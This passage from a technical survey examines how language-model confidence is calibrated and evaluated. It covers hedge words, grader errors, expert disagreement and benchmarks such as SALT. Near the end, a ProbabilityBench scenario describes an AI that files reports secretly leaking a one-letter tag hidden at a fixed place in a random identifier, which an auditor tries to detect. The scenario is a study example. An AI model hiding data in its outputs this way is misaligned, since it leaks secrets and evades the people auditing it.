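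Studies can agree on the average meaning of a probability word even when individuals interpret it very differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies into one table of probabilities to use as a standard for language models. A 1967 study put the average meaning of "likely" at 0.72, and a 1982 study supports a similar central value of 0.70. But in the 1982 study, a quarter of the answers were below 0.55 and a quarter were above 0.85.

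Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model calls it "likely". Two readers see the answer, and each will rely on it only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of being right. One takes "likely" to mean 85% and relies on the answer, while the other takes it to mean 55% and doesn't.

People read the same hedging word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, and the severity of the event also affects their reading. Language models interpret these words much as people do on average, but their interpretations shift with the probability they already assign to the statement. A simulated reader's answer may therefore partly reflect the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true instead of what the hedge would convey to a person.

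Larger datasets of hedges have not removed the disagreement. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate 10,000 hedged statements from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. They used the most careful raters' answers to calculate a typical range for each level of confidence, then discarded every rating outside it, which left only 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a 100 for a refusal to answer. But a filter like this also removes ratings from people who sincerely read a phrase in an unusual way, and the model has to write for them too.

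They then trained a small network to turn hedges into numbers. Its typical error was about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. Those errors measure distance from the average of the remaining ratings, so they don't show how well the network would predict any one reader's interpretation.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, preserve disagreement between readers by representing a hedged statement as a distribution of the probabilities they might take from it, rather than a single average. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, which is high when readers agree. Their method adjusts the mean to match how often such statements are right, then finds hedges with a distribution similar to the adjusted one and rewrites the answer with them. It does not change the concentration, because knowing whether statements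 are right or wrong does not show how much readers should agree. The readers in their experiments were language models, so the method still needs testing on people.

### Where the reader's decision leaves the target

A confidence number can serve readers with different thresholds better than a decision to answer or abstain. If the model outputs 0.70, a reader who needs 0.60 can use the answer and one who needs 0.90 can ignore it. But to serve readers at every threshold, the number has to equal the chance that the answer is right, as the averaging showed. For readers who take numbers at face value, the decision view therefore has the same target as the view that confidence should equal the chance of a correct answer. The decision view also provides a way to describe how much each error harms readers and which readers it harms.

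Serving the reader's decision conflicts with reporting what the model believes when readers misinterpret what they read. If a reader habitually halves every percentage, the model would have to state 80% to give that reader a calibrated forecast of 40%. Band and colleagues' definition would count this as calibrated for that reader, but it would mislead everyone else and misreport the model's belief. Asking the model for plain percentages and explaining what they mean seems safer than tailoring the text to each reader's mistakes, though it partly gives up the aim of serving readers as they are.

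Readers' existing knowledge creates a further difficulty. Suppose someone starts with no opinion on whether a claim is true, reads a book that makes it 75% likely, and then gets 75% from a model. If the two sources are independent, each contributes odds of 3 to 1, which multiply to 9 to 1, so the reader should be 90% sure. If the model learned the claim from the same book, the right figure is still 75%. The model's number is equally good in both cases, but a reader who wrongly assumes independence will be overconfident. Band and colleagues avoided this problem by telling readers to set their own knowledge aside, but a doctor reading a patient's notes should not do that.

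Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. A text can lead readers to calibrated forecasts about trivia but poor ones about a treatment. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their trivia questions are only a proxy for the questions people face in real decisions. The reference class problem therefore arises again, this time for groups of readers' questions rather than groups of answers.

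Finally, forecasts and penalties both need a correct answer to compare with. Suppose someone asks why the Tay Bridge fell and sets a threshold of 0.75, and the model can judge its chances only from the question. If the model's pass rate is 0.85 with the lenient grader, answering earns 0.4 points on average, so it should answer. If its pass rate is 0.45 with the strict grader, answering loses 1.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know".

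## Who decides whether a free-form answer is correct

The strict and lenient graders of the Tay Bridge answer have different requirements, but each applies its own standard without error. Real graders make mistakes, and these alone can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

### How a grader's mistakes change calibration

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.70 and the other half 0.20. Each confidence equals the true success rate for its half.

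| Confidence and true success rate | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Success rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.34 |

The model's true expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but the measured ECE is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.075. Nearly all of the measured error comes from the hard questions, where the model gives many wrong answers that the grader can accept by mistake. A model trained on the grader's verdicts would learn to state a confidence of 0.34 on the hard questions, which is 0.14 too high.

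*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for such mistakes. People label a sample of the answers, which shows how often the grader accepts right answers (a share $a$) and wrong ones (a share $b$). A true success rate $\theta$ then appears as

$$\hat p = a\,\theta + b\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\hat p - b}{a - b}$$

For the hard questions, this gives (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20, the true rate.

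The correction fails if the grader treats the new answers differently from those in the sample. Suppose a second model is right 65% of the time, but the grader is more lenient with it, accepting 95% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. The measured success rate is 0.74. Correcting this with the first model's acceptance rates gives 0.77, so the second model appears seven points better than a model with a true rate of 0.70, when it is five points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns of such reversals and found one in a case study with real data. The same can happen within a single model's answers if the grader is more lenient with high-confidence ones.

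The error rates in the example are not unusually high. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models grade students' answers about chemistry, general science and electronics. On average, the verdicts matched the human labels 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset, model size and method. When each model graded the same answer five times, all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases. Since more than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, at least a tenth of all verdicts must have been both unanimous and wrong, and asking the same grader again would not have exposed those errors.

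Some commercial models do better. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested six of them on students' explanations of high-school mathematics, and they agreed with the majority of three experts 88% to 93% of the time.

### Random mistakes pull AUROC towards one half

A grader's mistakes also affect AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Suppose first that the mistakes are unrelated to confidence. Let $u$ be the share of accepted answers that are really right, $v$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, and $A$ the true AUROC. Draw one accepted and one rejected answer at random.

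- With probability $uv$, the grader is right about both, and the accepted answer has the higher confidence with probability $A$.
- With probability $(1-u)(1-v)$, the grader is wrong about both, and the accepted answer has the higher confidence with probability $1-A$.
- Otherwise both answers are really right or both are really wrong, so either is equally likely to have the higher confidence.

Adding these up gives the measured AUROC, $A'$:

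$$A' - \tfrac12 = (u + v - 1)\left(A - \tfrac12\right)$$

This follows from an analysis in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025). *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives the special case in which half of the answers are right and the grader reverses each verdict with probability $p$. The measured AUROC is then $A(1-2p)+p$, where $A$ is the AUROC under error-free grading.

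The table applies the general formula to the grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| True AUROC | Measured when 70% of answers are right | Measured when 20% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the grader makes errors, every confidence method loses the same fraction of its lead over chance, so the best method loses the most points and a method that performs at chance loses none. A good method usually gives right answers high confidence, so a right answer that the grader wrongly rejects usually counts as a confident mistake.

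In their appendix, Santilli and colleagues write that grader errors that are independent of the confidence method bias AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected ranking of the methods unchanged. Elsewhere they seem to contradict this by writing that AUROC remains "unbiased" under the same condition. The two statements are consistent if "unbiased" refers to the comparison between methods, not to the AUROC values. The ranking holds as long as $u + v$ is greater than 1.

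Even so, random errors shrink the gap between the two best methods, so ranking them takes more graded answers. In the table, the gap falls from 0.17 to 0.12 on the easier questions and to 0.08 on the harder ones.

### Mistakes that favour some methods

The ranking itself can change if the grader's mistakes are related to confidence. Answer length is the best-documented cause. Many researchers grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and accept those that score above a threshold such as 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its score is 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1), or 0.29, so the grader rejects it. The grader would accept the wrong answer "Not Paris", which scores 0.67.

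Long answers also get low confidence from methods that multiply token probabilities. If the grader wrongly rejects a long correct answer, such a method may get credit for detecting a mistake the model never made.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods using seven graders, four models and four sets of questions, and included answer length as a simple baseline. Length competed well with the confidence methods when the graders relied on shared words or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when the graders were language models.

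Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. Language-model graders matched these human judgements most closely, so they recommend using such graders, but only after checking them against human judgements on the same task. They warn that using one model both to grade answers and to produce confidence scores could make the scores look better than they are, because the grades and the scores may reflect the same mistakes.

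The choice of grader can change which method ranks best. For each of 14 methods, Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the grader under which it performed best. They compared these results with a reference that averaged over several language-model graders. The table shows how often some of the methods ranked in the top three.

| Confidence method | With the reference | With the most favourable grader |
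|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, based on average token probability | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

All but one of the 14 methods gained something. This doesn't show that anyone has chosen a grader dishonestly, but someone who tries several graders and reports the one with the clearest result could favour their own method without meaning to.

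Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating AUROC separately with several language-model graders, using different models and prompts, and averaging the results. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC was as high as 0.04, enough to hide many differences between methods. Using four graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

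Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the graders make, which can happen when the answer key they share is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions from TriviaQA, a popular trivia dataset, on which their graders disagreed most. Most had obvious faults. For the question of what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, the key has "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another question is about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", but it doesn't give the year. The human judges in the study by Santilli and colleagues would have had the same problem, because they were instructed to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

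Another approach is to correct the grader's known biases directly. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration within a group of cases. For example, a grader may be overconfident when it judges answers from its own model family. The method adjusts the grader's probabilities for many such groups together. The paper tests it on graders that choose the better of two answers, so the results may not carry over to graders that mark answers right or wrong.

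### How often researchers check their graders

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined how researchers grade answers when they test confidence methods. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers from 2020 to March 2026 and found 67 relevant studies. Six used human labels. The other 61 (91%) were counted as using automated grading, including seven whose grader could not be identified. Of those 61, 14 (23%) checked the grader against human judgments. The 2024 paper by Shuchang Tao and co-authors, which pointed out the missing gold standard, is among those that did not.

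Ilia and Aziz then measured how much this matters. They had four small Llama and Qwen models answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which are ambiguous. A person judged every answer. The researchers also graded the answers automatically, using exact matching, several similarity measures with various thresholds, and two language models. For each set of verdicts, they calculated the AUROC of seven confidence methods, including stated confidence, semantic entropy and the model's probability that its own answer was true.

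They sorted the graders by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a grader accepts most right answers and few wrong ones. Good graders scored above 0.7, medium ones between 0.3 and 0.7, and poor ones below 0.3. The grader in the opening example would score 0.91 if 70% of answers were right. The table averages each group's results over the 12 combinations of model and question set, though one combination had no medium graders.

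| Confidence method, ranked by human verdicts | AUROC with human verdicts | Change with good graders | Change with medium graders | Change with poor graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

The best methods lose the most, as the formula for random mistakes predicts. But random mistakes would lower the worst method's score from 0.58 towards 0.50, and poor graders instead raised it to about 0.70, above the best method's score of 0.65 with the same graders. The graders' mistakes must therefore have been related to confidence. In nine of the 12 combinations, the worst method was predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of whole answers and so tends to depend on their length. A length bias shared by the graders and predictive entropy is a plausible explanation, although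 Ilia and Aziz did not test it.

The table probably overstates the losses somewhat. Each combination had only 100 answers, and the same human verdicts were used both to pick the best method and to measure its AUROC, so part of that method's lead was probably luck. Another set of verdicts would remove that part and could narrow the gap between the best and worst methods, but luck wouldn't explain why poor graders reversed their order.

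A high F1 does not guarantee a reliable ranking either. Even among graders that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of the confidence methods much better than others. F1 does not show whether a grader's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to label a small sample by hand and check whether the automated grader ranks the confidence methods as people do. A check reported in another paper is not enough, because the result depends on the task, the models and the methods compared.

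All of these answers were short. For long answers, the same check would be at least as necessary and much more expensive.

### When experts disagree

Human verdicts can differ too. Ilia and Aziz had a second person judge the answers in two of their 12 combinations. Agreement was 0.88 on trivia but 0.75 on ambiguous questions, measured by kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

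The study by Burleigh, of the online education provider Khan Academy, shows most clearly how such disagreement affects measures of confidence. Students explained their reasoning about a mathematics problem to a chatbot. A language model then decided whether they had shown a particular piece of understanding and stated its confidence in that decision. Three experts made each of the same 2,100 decisions. They were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on the other 213. A model's decision counted as right if it matched the majority.

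| Model | AUROC, unanimous | AUROC, split | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.876 | 0.620 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.778 | 0.595 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.066 | 0.374 |

The models made yes-or-no decisions, not free-form answers, but the results show how much a measure of confidence can depend on whether the experts agree. All three models look far worse on the split decisions. These may be harder, but the majority label is also less reliable. Suppose that two thirds of all experts would say yes, a student had shown the understanding. Panels of three would often split on this case, and in a third of those splits the majority would say no. A model that always gave the most common expert answer would then match the panel majority in only two thirds of the splits.

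The experts took nearly one standard deviation longer over the decisions they split on, which suggests that these cases were difficult and that the splits weren't mainly careless slips. On the 139 decisions where Claude Haiku was least confident, its agreement with the majority had a kappa of 0.21. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.47 on the same decisions, still far below its 0.82 over all decisions.

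Calibrating a model to majority labels hides disagreement among the people who chose the labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied a standard method that adjusts all of a classifier's probabilities with a single number, its temperature. When the temperature is fitted to majority labels, it pushes confidence towards 1 even for a label that only 70 of 100 people chose. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this temperature is too low, which understates people's uncertainty.

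They measured ECE against the label of a randomly chosen person. On sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, the classifier RoBERTa-Large had an ECE of 27.8% before adjustment. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced this to 10.6%, and fitting it to everyone's labels reduced it to 3.2%. On photographs with about 51 labels each, another classifier's figures were 5.0%, 4.3% and 1.5%. A more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than the temperature alone on both datasets, which suggests that the main problem was using majority labels as the target.

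Using one randomly chosen person's label for each example worked about as well (2.8% ECE) as using everyone's (1.5%). This works for the same reason the Brier score does. If 70% of people would choose a label, a random person's choice matches it with probability 0.7, so the best confidence is 0.7. A developer with money for 3,000 human judgements could therefore collect one on each of 3,000 answers instead of three on each of 1,000.

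Tao, Luo and colleagues used photographs, sentence pairs and medical images, and they generated the expert labels for the medical images artificially. None of these tasks involved free-form answers. The argument about a random person's choice would apply equally to verdicts on free-form answers, because it only requires each person to accept or reject the answer. They did not test whether calibration would improve as much there.

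### Whose verdict should count

Suppose 100 people judge the original answer about the Tay Bridge. Sixty accept it because it gives the right cause, and forty reject it because the bridge had not been open for three years. The target could be the majority's verdict (1), the share who accept the answer (0.60), or the verdict of the person who asked, which is 1 for some people and 0 for others. The best choice depends on why the graders disagree.

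If graders disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes, the majority verdict is a better target than the share of graders who accept the answer. Suppose each of three graders misjudges a plainly right answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong only 2.8% of the time. The share who accept the answer averages 0.90, so using it as the target would teach the model to be only about 90% confident in an answer that is plainly right.

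If graders apply the same standard carefully and still disagree, the share who accept an answer is more informative than the majority verdict. For example, a teacher can see from the share that an explanation is borderline. But the share measures opinion, and most people can be wrong about a fact. If 70 of 100 graders believe a popular misconception, a model scores best by stating it with 70% confidence when the target is the share, and with certainty when the target is the majority verdict. Correcting either target requires evidence about the fact itself, such as a reliable document.

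The graders disagree about the Tay Bridge answer for a different reason. They agree on the facts but require different things of the answer. As a confidence target, the share of graders who accept it would be too low for lenient readers and too high for strict ones, as happens when a model is trained on a mixture of strict and lenient verdicts.

When an answer passes one standard but fails another, the reader's own standard should decide. Readers usually can't judge the answer themselves, since people ask questions because they don't know the answers. But they can say what they need, and a competent grader can apply that standard to the answers used for training and testing. The model could then estimate its pass rate under each standard from the question alone. For a question about a cause, it might report an 85% chance that it has the cause right and a 45% chance that every detail is right.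 This requires a set of graded answers for each standard and a check of the grader's mistakes on each set. A service that can support only one standard could state it next to the number, so that readers who need a stricter one know that the number does not apply to them.

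## How a proposed confidence target can be tested

A reader who has chosen a grading standard must still choose a confidence target. Under the strict standard, the model should state 0.70 for its answer about the Tay Bridge if the target is agreement, or 0.45 if the target is the pass rate. Choosing between them requires a test that at least one of the two numbers could fail.

### Every target passes its own test

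Each view has its own measure of success. If confidence is meant to be the chance of a correct answer, it is compared with verdicts on whether answers are correct. If it is meant to be agreement, it is compared with how often repeated answers agree. The other three views use grades, estimates of the model's belief, and the results of readers' decisions. A signal that always equals its target gets the best possible score on that target's measure but often scores poorly on the others. The score measures how well the signal matches the target, not whether the target was a good choice.

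Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) ask in *Position*, "who defines how uncertain the model should be?" They argue that nobody can observe the right amount of uncertainty, so researchers use correctness as a substitute, and that correctness is disputed for open-ended answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, also hold that uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers therefore have to pick something that does have one, such as correctness or faithfulness to a supplied document, and most pick correctness.

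Signals that people treat as measures of the same thing can disagree widely. Chen and colleagues used each of three such signals to list the most uncertain 10% of questions in a science dataset. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of questions on both by the number on either. The overlap between the lists from semantic entropy and from the probability the model gave to its own answer being true was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists.

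Chen and colleagues avoid the circularity by judging confidence against correctness. They consider the objection that a model sincerely convinced of a falsehood should report high confidence, and that the fault then lies with the model. They reply that such a report gives no protection against mistakes, and that researchers already judge signals by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. That practice is good evidence of what most researchers want, but it can't refute someone who wants a report of the model's belief, because that person would reject the measure too.

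A better test would use a requirement that supporters of several targets accept.

### Calibration accepts too many numbers

Requiring calibration rules out very little. Suppose a model gets 620 of 1,000 answers right. It could give a confidence of 0.62 every time, as Mistral nearly did with its own accuracy after CONQORD training. Or it could give 0.90 for 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.34 for the other 500, of which 170 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 in both cases, although the second set of confidences is far more informative.

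Demanding calibration on every subset goes too far in the other direction, since only a perfect predictor would pass, as Lily Hu pointed out. Among the 380 wrong answers, the constant signal is 0.62 too high. The informative one gives 0.90 to 50 of them and 0.34 to 330, an average of 0.41, so it is miscalibrated there too. For any calibrated signal $q$ with overall accuracy $a$, the average confidence among the wrong answers is

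$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{1-a}$$

This is 0 only if every confidence is exactly 0 or 1.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show that calibration allows many different targets. They simulated 100,000 questions, with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
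| Pass rate of the question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For a right answer to a question with a pass rate of 0.8, the three signals are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. All three are calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one. The Brier score and AUROC can rank them, but they favor signals that carry more information about the verdict, and people who support agreement or belief as the target don't claim that it provides this information.

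### Stability when only the wording changes

Xia and colleagues propose three further requirements. Rewording the prompt should not change the confidence in an answer, nor should rewording the answer without changing its meaning. Confidence should change when the answer's meaning changes. Testing these requirements takes a judge of which answers mean the same (they used GPT-4o), but no verdicts on whether the answers are correct.

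They tested five signals on nine models and four sets of short factual questions. The table shows averages over the models. Spread is the standard deviation of the confidence, and sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

| Signal | Spread over prompts | Spread over reworded answers | Sensitivity | Brier score |
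|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Token probability, rescaled to fit verdicts | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.239 |
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.382 |
| Probability that its own answer is true | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.229 | 0.276 |
| Separate model trained on verdicts | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.211 |
| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.337 |

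Stated confidence depended most on the prompt. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 when the researchers changed the confidence scale and the wording of the prompt. The separately trained model had the best Brier score and varied least across prompts, but it was less sensitive to meaning than random numbers were.

Some of these differences probably come from scale. Rescaling squeezes token probabilities into a narrower range, which shrinks both kinds of spread and the sensitivity. A signal that ran from 0.60 to 0.70 would look very stable because its values could never differ by more than 0.10.

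Most of this tests the estimator. If confidence should equal the chance that an answer is correct, then two answers with the same meaning should get the same number. A signal that gives them different numbers has missed the target, but that isn't evidence that the target is wrong. The sensitivity requirement, however, does count against one target, the question's pass rate, when it is used as the confidence in a finished answer. In the simulation, the pass rate had perfect stability but a sensitivity of 0, because it was the same for right and wrong answers to a question.

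Supporters of other targets can reject the requirements. Two translations may have the same meaning but differ in quality, and two phrasings may lead a reader to different decisions. If rewording a prompt really changes what a model believes, an honest confidence report should change too. Even when the target is correctness, high sensitivity isn't always good. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen are different answers to the question about headaches, but a model that has learned that both are right should give them the same confidence.

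Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in a model's reasoning, such as "options hmm", that go with high confidence in its final choice. Telling Qwen3 to avoid the five strongest phrases reduced its ECE from 0.198 to 0.166, but telling it to use them reduced its ECE to 0.167, so the phrases themselves may not be the cause. The style instructions changed accuracy as well as the confidence scores, so this test isolates the effect of wording less well than rewording a finished answer does.

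Testing stability can reveal a bad confidence signal without an answer key, as can the coherence tests that Matta and colleagues applied to related questions. But a stable signal can still be wrong, since a model could give the same wrong answer a confidence of 0.95 under every prompt.

### Calibration within groups of questions

Another way to strengthen calibration is to require it within groups that matter to users. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define this as

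$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

for every confidence $p$ and every group $g$ of questions and answers. In their example, a model gives four answers a confidence of 0.8, and their true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the model is calibrated overall. But if one user asks only the first two questions and another only the last two, the success rates they can expect are 0.65 and 0.95.

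To form groups, they had a small language model turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, then put pairs with similar numbers together. They corrected the confidences within each group, using information from the other groups when a group had few pairs. The table shows results for confidence percentages stated by a Mistral model on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The last column is the accuracy of the answers above a confidence cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs.

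| Correction | Error within groups | Accuracy above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.255 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.352 | 0.132 |
| Correction within groups | 0.149 | 0.306 |

The middle column improves partly because the test used the same groups as the correction. The last column is a more independent check, though Manggala and colleagues also chose their settings to do well on it. Ordinary calibration nearly halved the error, but the last column shows that it also halved the usefulness of the confidence for deciding which answers to keep.

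Adding groups makes the requirement stricter but also harder to check. Suppose an ideal forecaster gives 0.8 to answers that each have exactly that chance of being right, and a tester examines 50 separate groups of 100 answers. Chance alone would put the worst group's accuracy about ten percentage points away from 80%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulated cases with known true probabilities. Even the true probabilities had an estimated error above 0 at every sample size when tested on about 50 overlapping groups.

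Dawid found that, with unlimited data, requiring calibration on enough groups leaves essentially one possible set of confidence values. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme, in which each case is its own group and the only value that passes is the true probability of the outcome given that case.

The result of this procedure depends on what counts as the outcome $c$, so the procedure does not prove that confidence should equal the chance of a correct answer. It leads to that chance if $c$ is a verdict on correctness, to the agreement rate if $c$ is 1 whenever the model's next answer means the same, and to the expected grade if $c$ is an expert's grade. Reconciling rival forecasts has the same limitation, because it also compares them with an outcome that someone has already chosen. Grouping makes the number for a given target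 more exact but does not determine which target to use.

### Tasks with an exact answer

Chen and colleagues want every confidence method to pass tests in settings where a program can check the answer before anyone applies it to open-ended questions. Long answers rarely allow this, since they need graders, and graders make mistakes. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built a benchmark called SALT in which every question has exactly one correct long answer. Its main analysis uses six tasks:

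- multiplying matrices
- computing Kronecker products, another way of combining matrices
- predicting what a Python program will output
- deducing which statements are true from logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- listing every word of some kind, such as animals, in a passage

Each answer splits into units, such as one number in a matrix, and into lines, such as a row of the matrix. A program generates the questions and compares every unit with the known answer. Amit and colleagues tested 55 models on the six tasks, which contain 1,748 questions with 54,797 units.

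Confidence was poor at locating mistakes within an answer. When comparing units in the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. When the comparison pooled all answers, confidence ranked whole lines significantly better than single units. A model's confidence may therefore help identify which row of a matrix is doubtful, but not which number. Signals based on token probabilities beat stated confidence at both calibration and ranking, but the best signal for calibration was not the best for ranking. Correcting confidences in bins gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse.

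Reasoning improved accuracy by 78% and ECE by 61% on average, relative to similar models or prompts without it, but reduced AUROC by 23%. ECE improved because accuracy did. For example, if a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

SALT also shows that mistakes in a long answer aren't independent. In the DNA task, each letter depends only on the matching letter in the question. Yet when Amit and colleagues inserted mistakes into the part of the answer already written, the model was more likely to get the next letter wrong. Multiplying the confidences of separate claims as if they were independent could therefore give the wrong confidence for a long answer, even when no fact in it depends on another.

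Even without a grader, someone has to choose the standard for judging answers. SALT compares units by position. If a model copies a 100-letter DNA answer but leaves out the tenth letter, every later letter is one place early. The first nine letters match and about a quarter of the other 90 match by chance, so the answer scores roughly 32%. Someone who only wanted to know how many letters the model had translated correctly would call it nearly perfect. Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving alignment, which changed the results on some tasks, but they defended the strict one as more realistic.

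Amit and colleagues checked whether the signals that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere, and the findings transferred only in part. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the rank correlation with SALT was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE when they used whole lines. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the match was weak. Advice and explanations differ from SALT even more than MMLU-Pro does, because copying errors in a long sequence have little in common with a false belief about why a bridge fell or with leaving out the most important fact.

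Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by arguing that even a free-form answer contains claims that are either true or false. A legal argument can take many forms, but the case it cites either exists or doesn't. Their response works for the date the Tay Bridge fell, but it helps less with how much each cause contributed to the fall, because checking the separate facts doesn't settle that question.

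More fundamentally, SALT can't be used to choose between targets because every question in it has a single right answer and every unit has a definite verdict. This excludes questions with several right answers and questions on which experts disagree, which are cases where the targets differ most. A signal that fails on SALT is a poor guide to correctness, but a signal that succeeds could still measure the wrong thing on other questions.

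ProbabilityBench goes a step further than SALT by fixing the right confidence as well as the outcome. In one of its simulated worlds, an AI that files reports may leak a secret one-letter tag by writing it at a fixed place in a random identifier. It does so in half of all cases. Suppose an auditor knows only that the tag is one of eight letters, and finds one of those eight at that place. A leak would make this certain, while chance would produce it 8 times in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

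$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76$$

An auditor who knew the exact tag and found it there should be 96% sure. Here a confidence between 0 and 1 can be right or wrong for a single case, but only given what the auditor has seen.

It also depends on what the auditor knows about the world. Dai and colleagues didn't tell the models where the tag would appear, and left them to learn it from 25 past cases. A model that misses 0.76 may be reporting its uncertainty accurately but not have worked out the rule. More examples didn't always help. In a world about peer review, the model Jev was closer to the true probabilities with 50 examples than with none, but GPT-5.6 Luna was further away. Every question in these worlds asks whether some event happened, so testing a target in them means assuming from the start that the target is the chance of that event.

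### Decisions the target was not built for

If no target can be refuted by its own measure, supporters of rival targets could agree on a decision in advance and compare whose confidence numbers lead to better results. Suppose a model gives two answers. It gives the first in 95% of its runs, but only half of such answers are right. It gives the second, which names one of several good drugs, in 30% of its runs, and 90% of such answers are right.

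For a threshold of 0.75, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A reader guided by agreement accepts the first answer, which has a 0.5 chance of being right, and declines the second, scoring 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point on average. A reader guided by the chance of being right declines the first and accepts the second, which has a 0.9 chance of being right, scoring 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average.

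This result is not quite fair to agreement, because the points come from the same verdicts that define the competing target, the chance of being right. If a company loses money whenever two customers get different replies, agreement correctly identifies the second answer as the problem, and the chance of being right does not. A more independent test would measure something that was not used to calculate either target, such as the minutes an editor spends correcting each answer or whether a repair based on the answer works. Similarly, training for evenly spread thresholds should be tested with readers who all need to be 95% sure.

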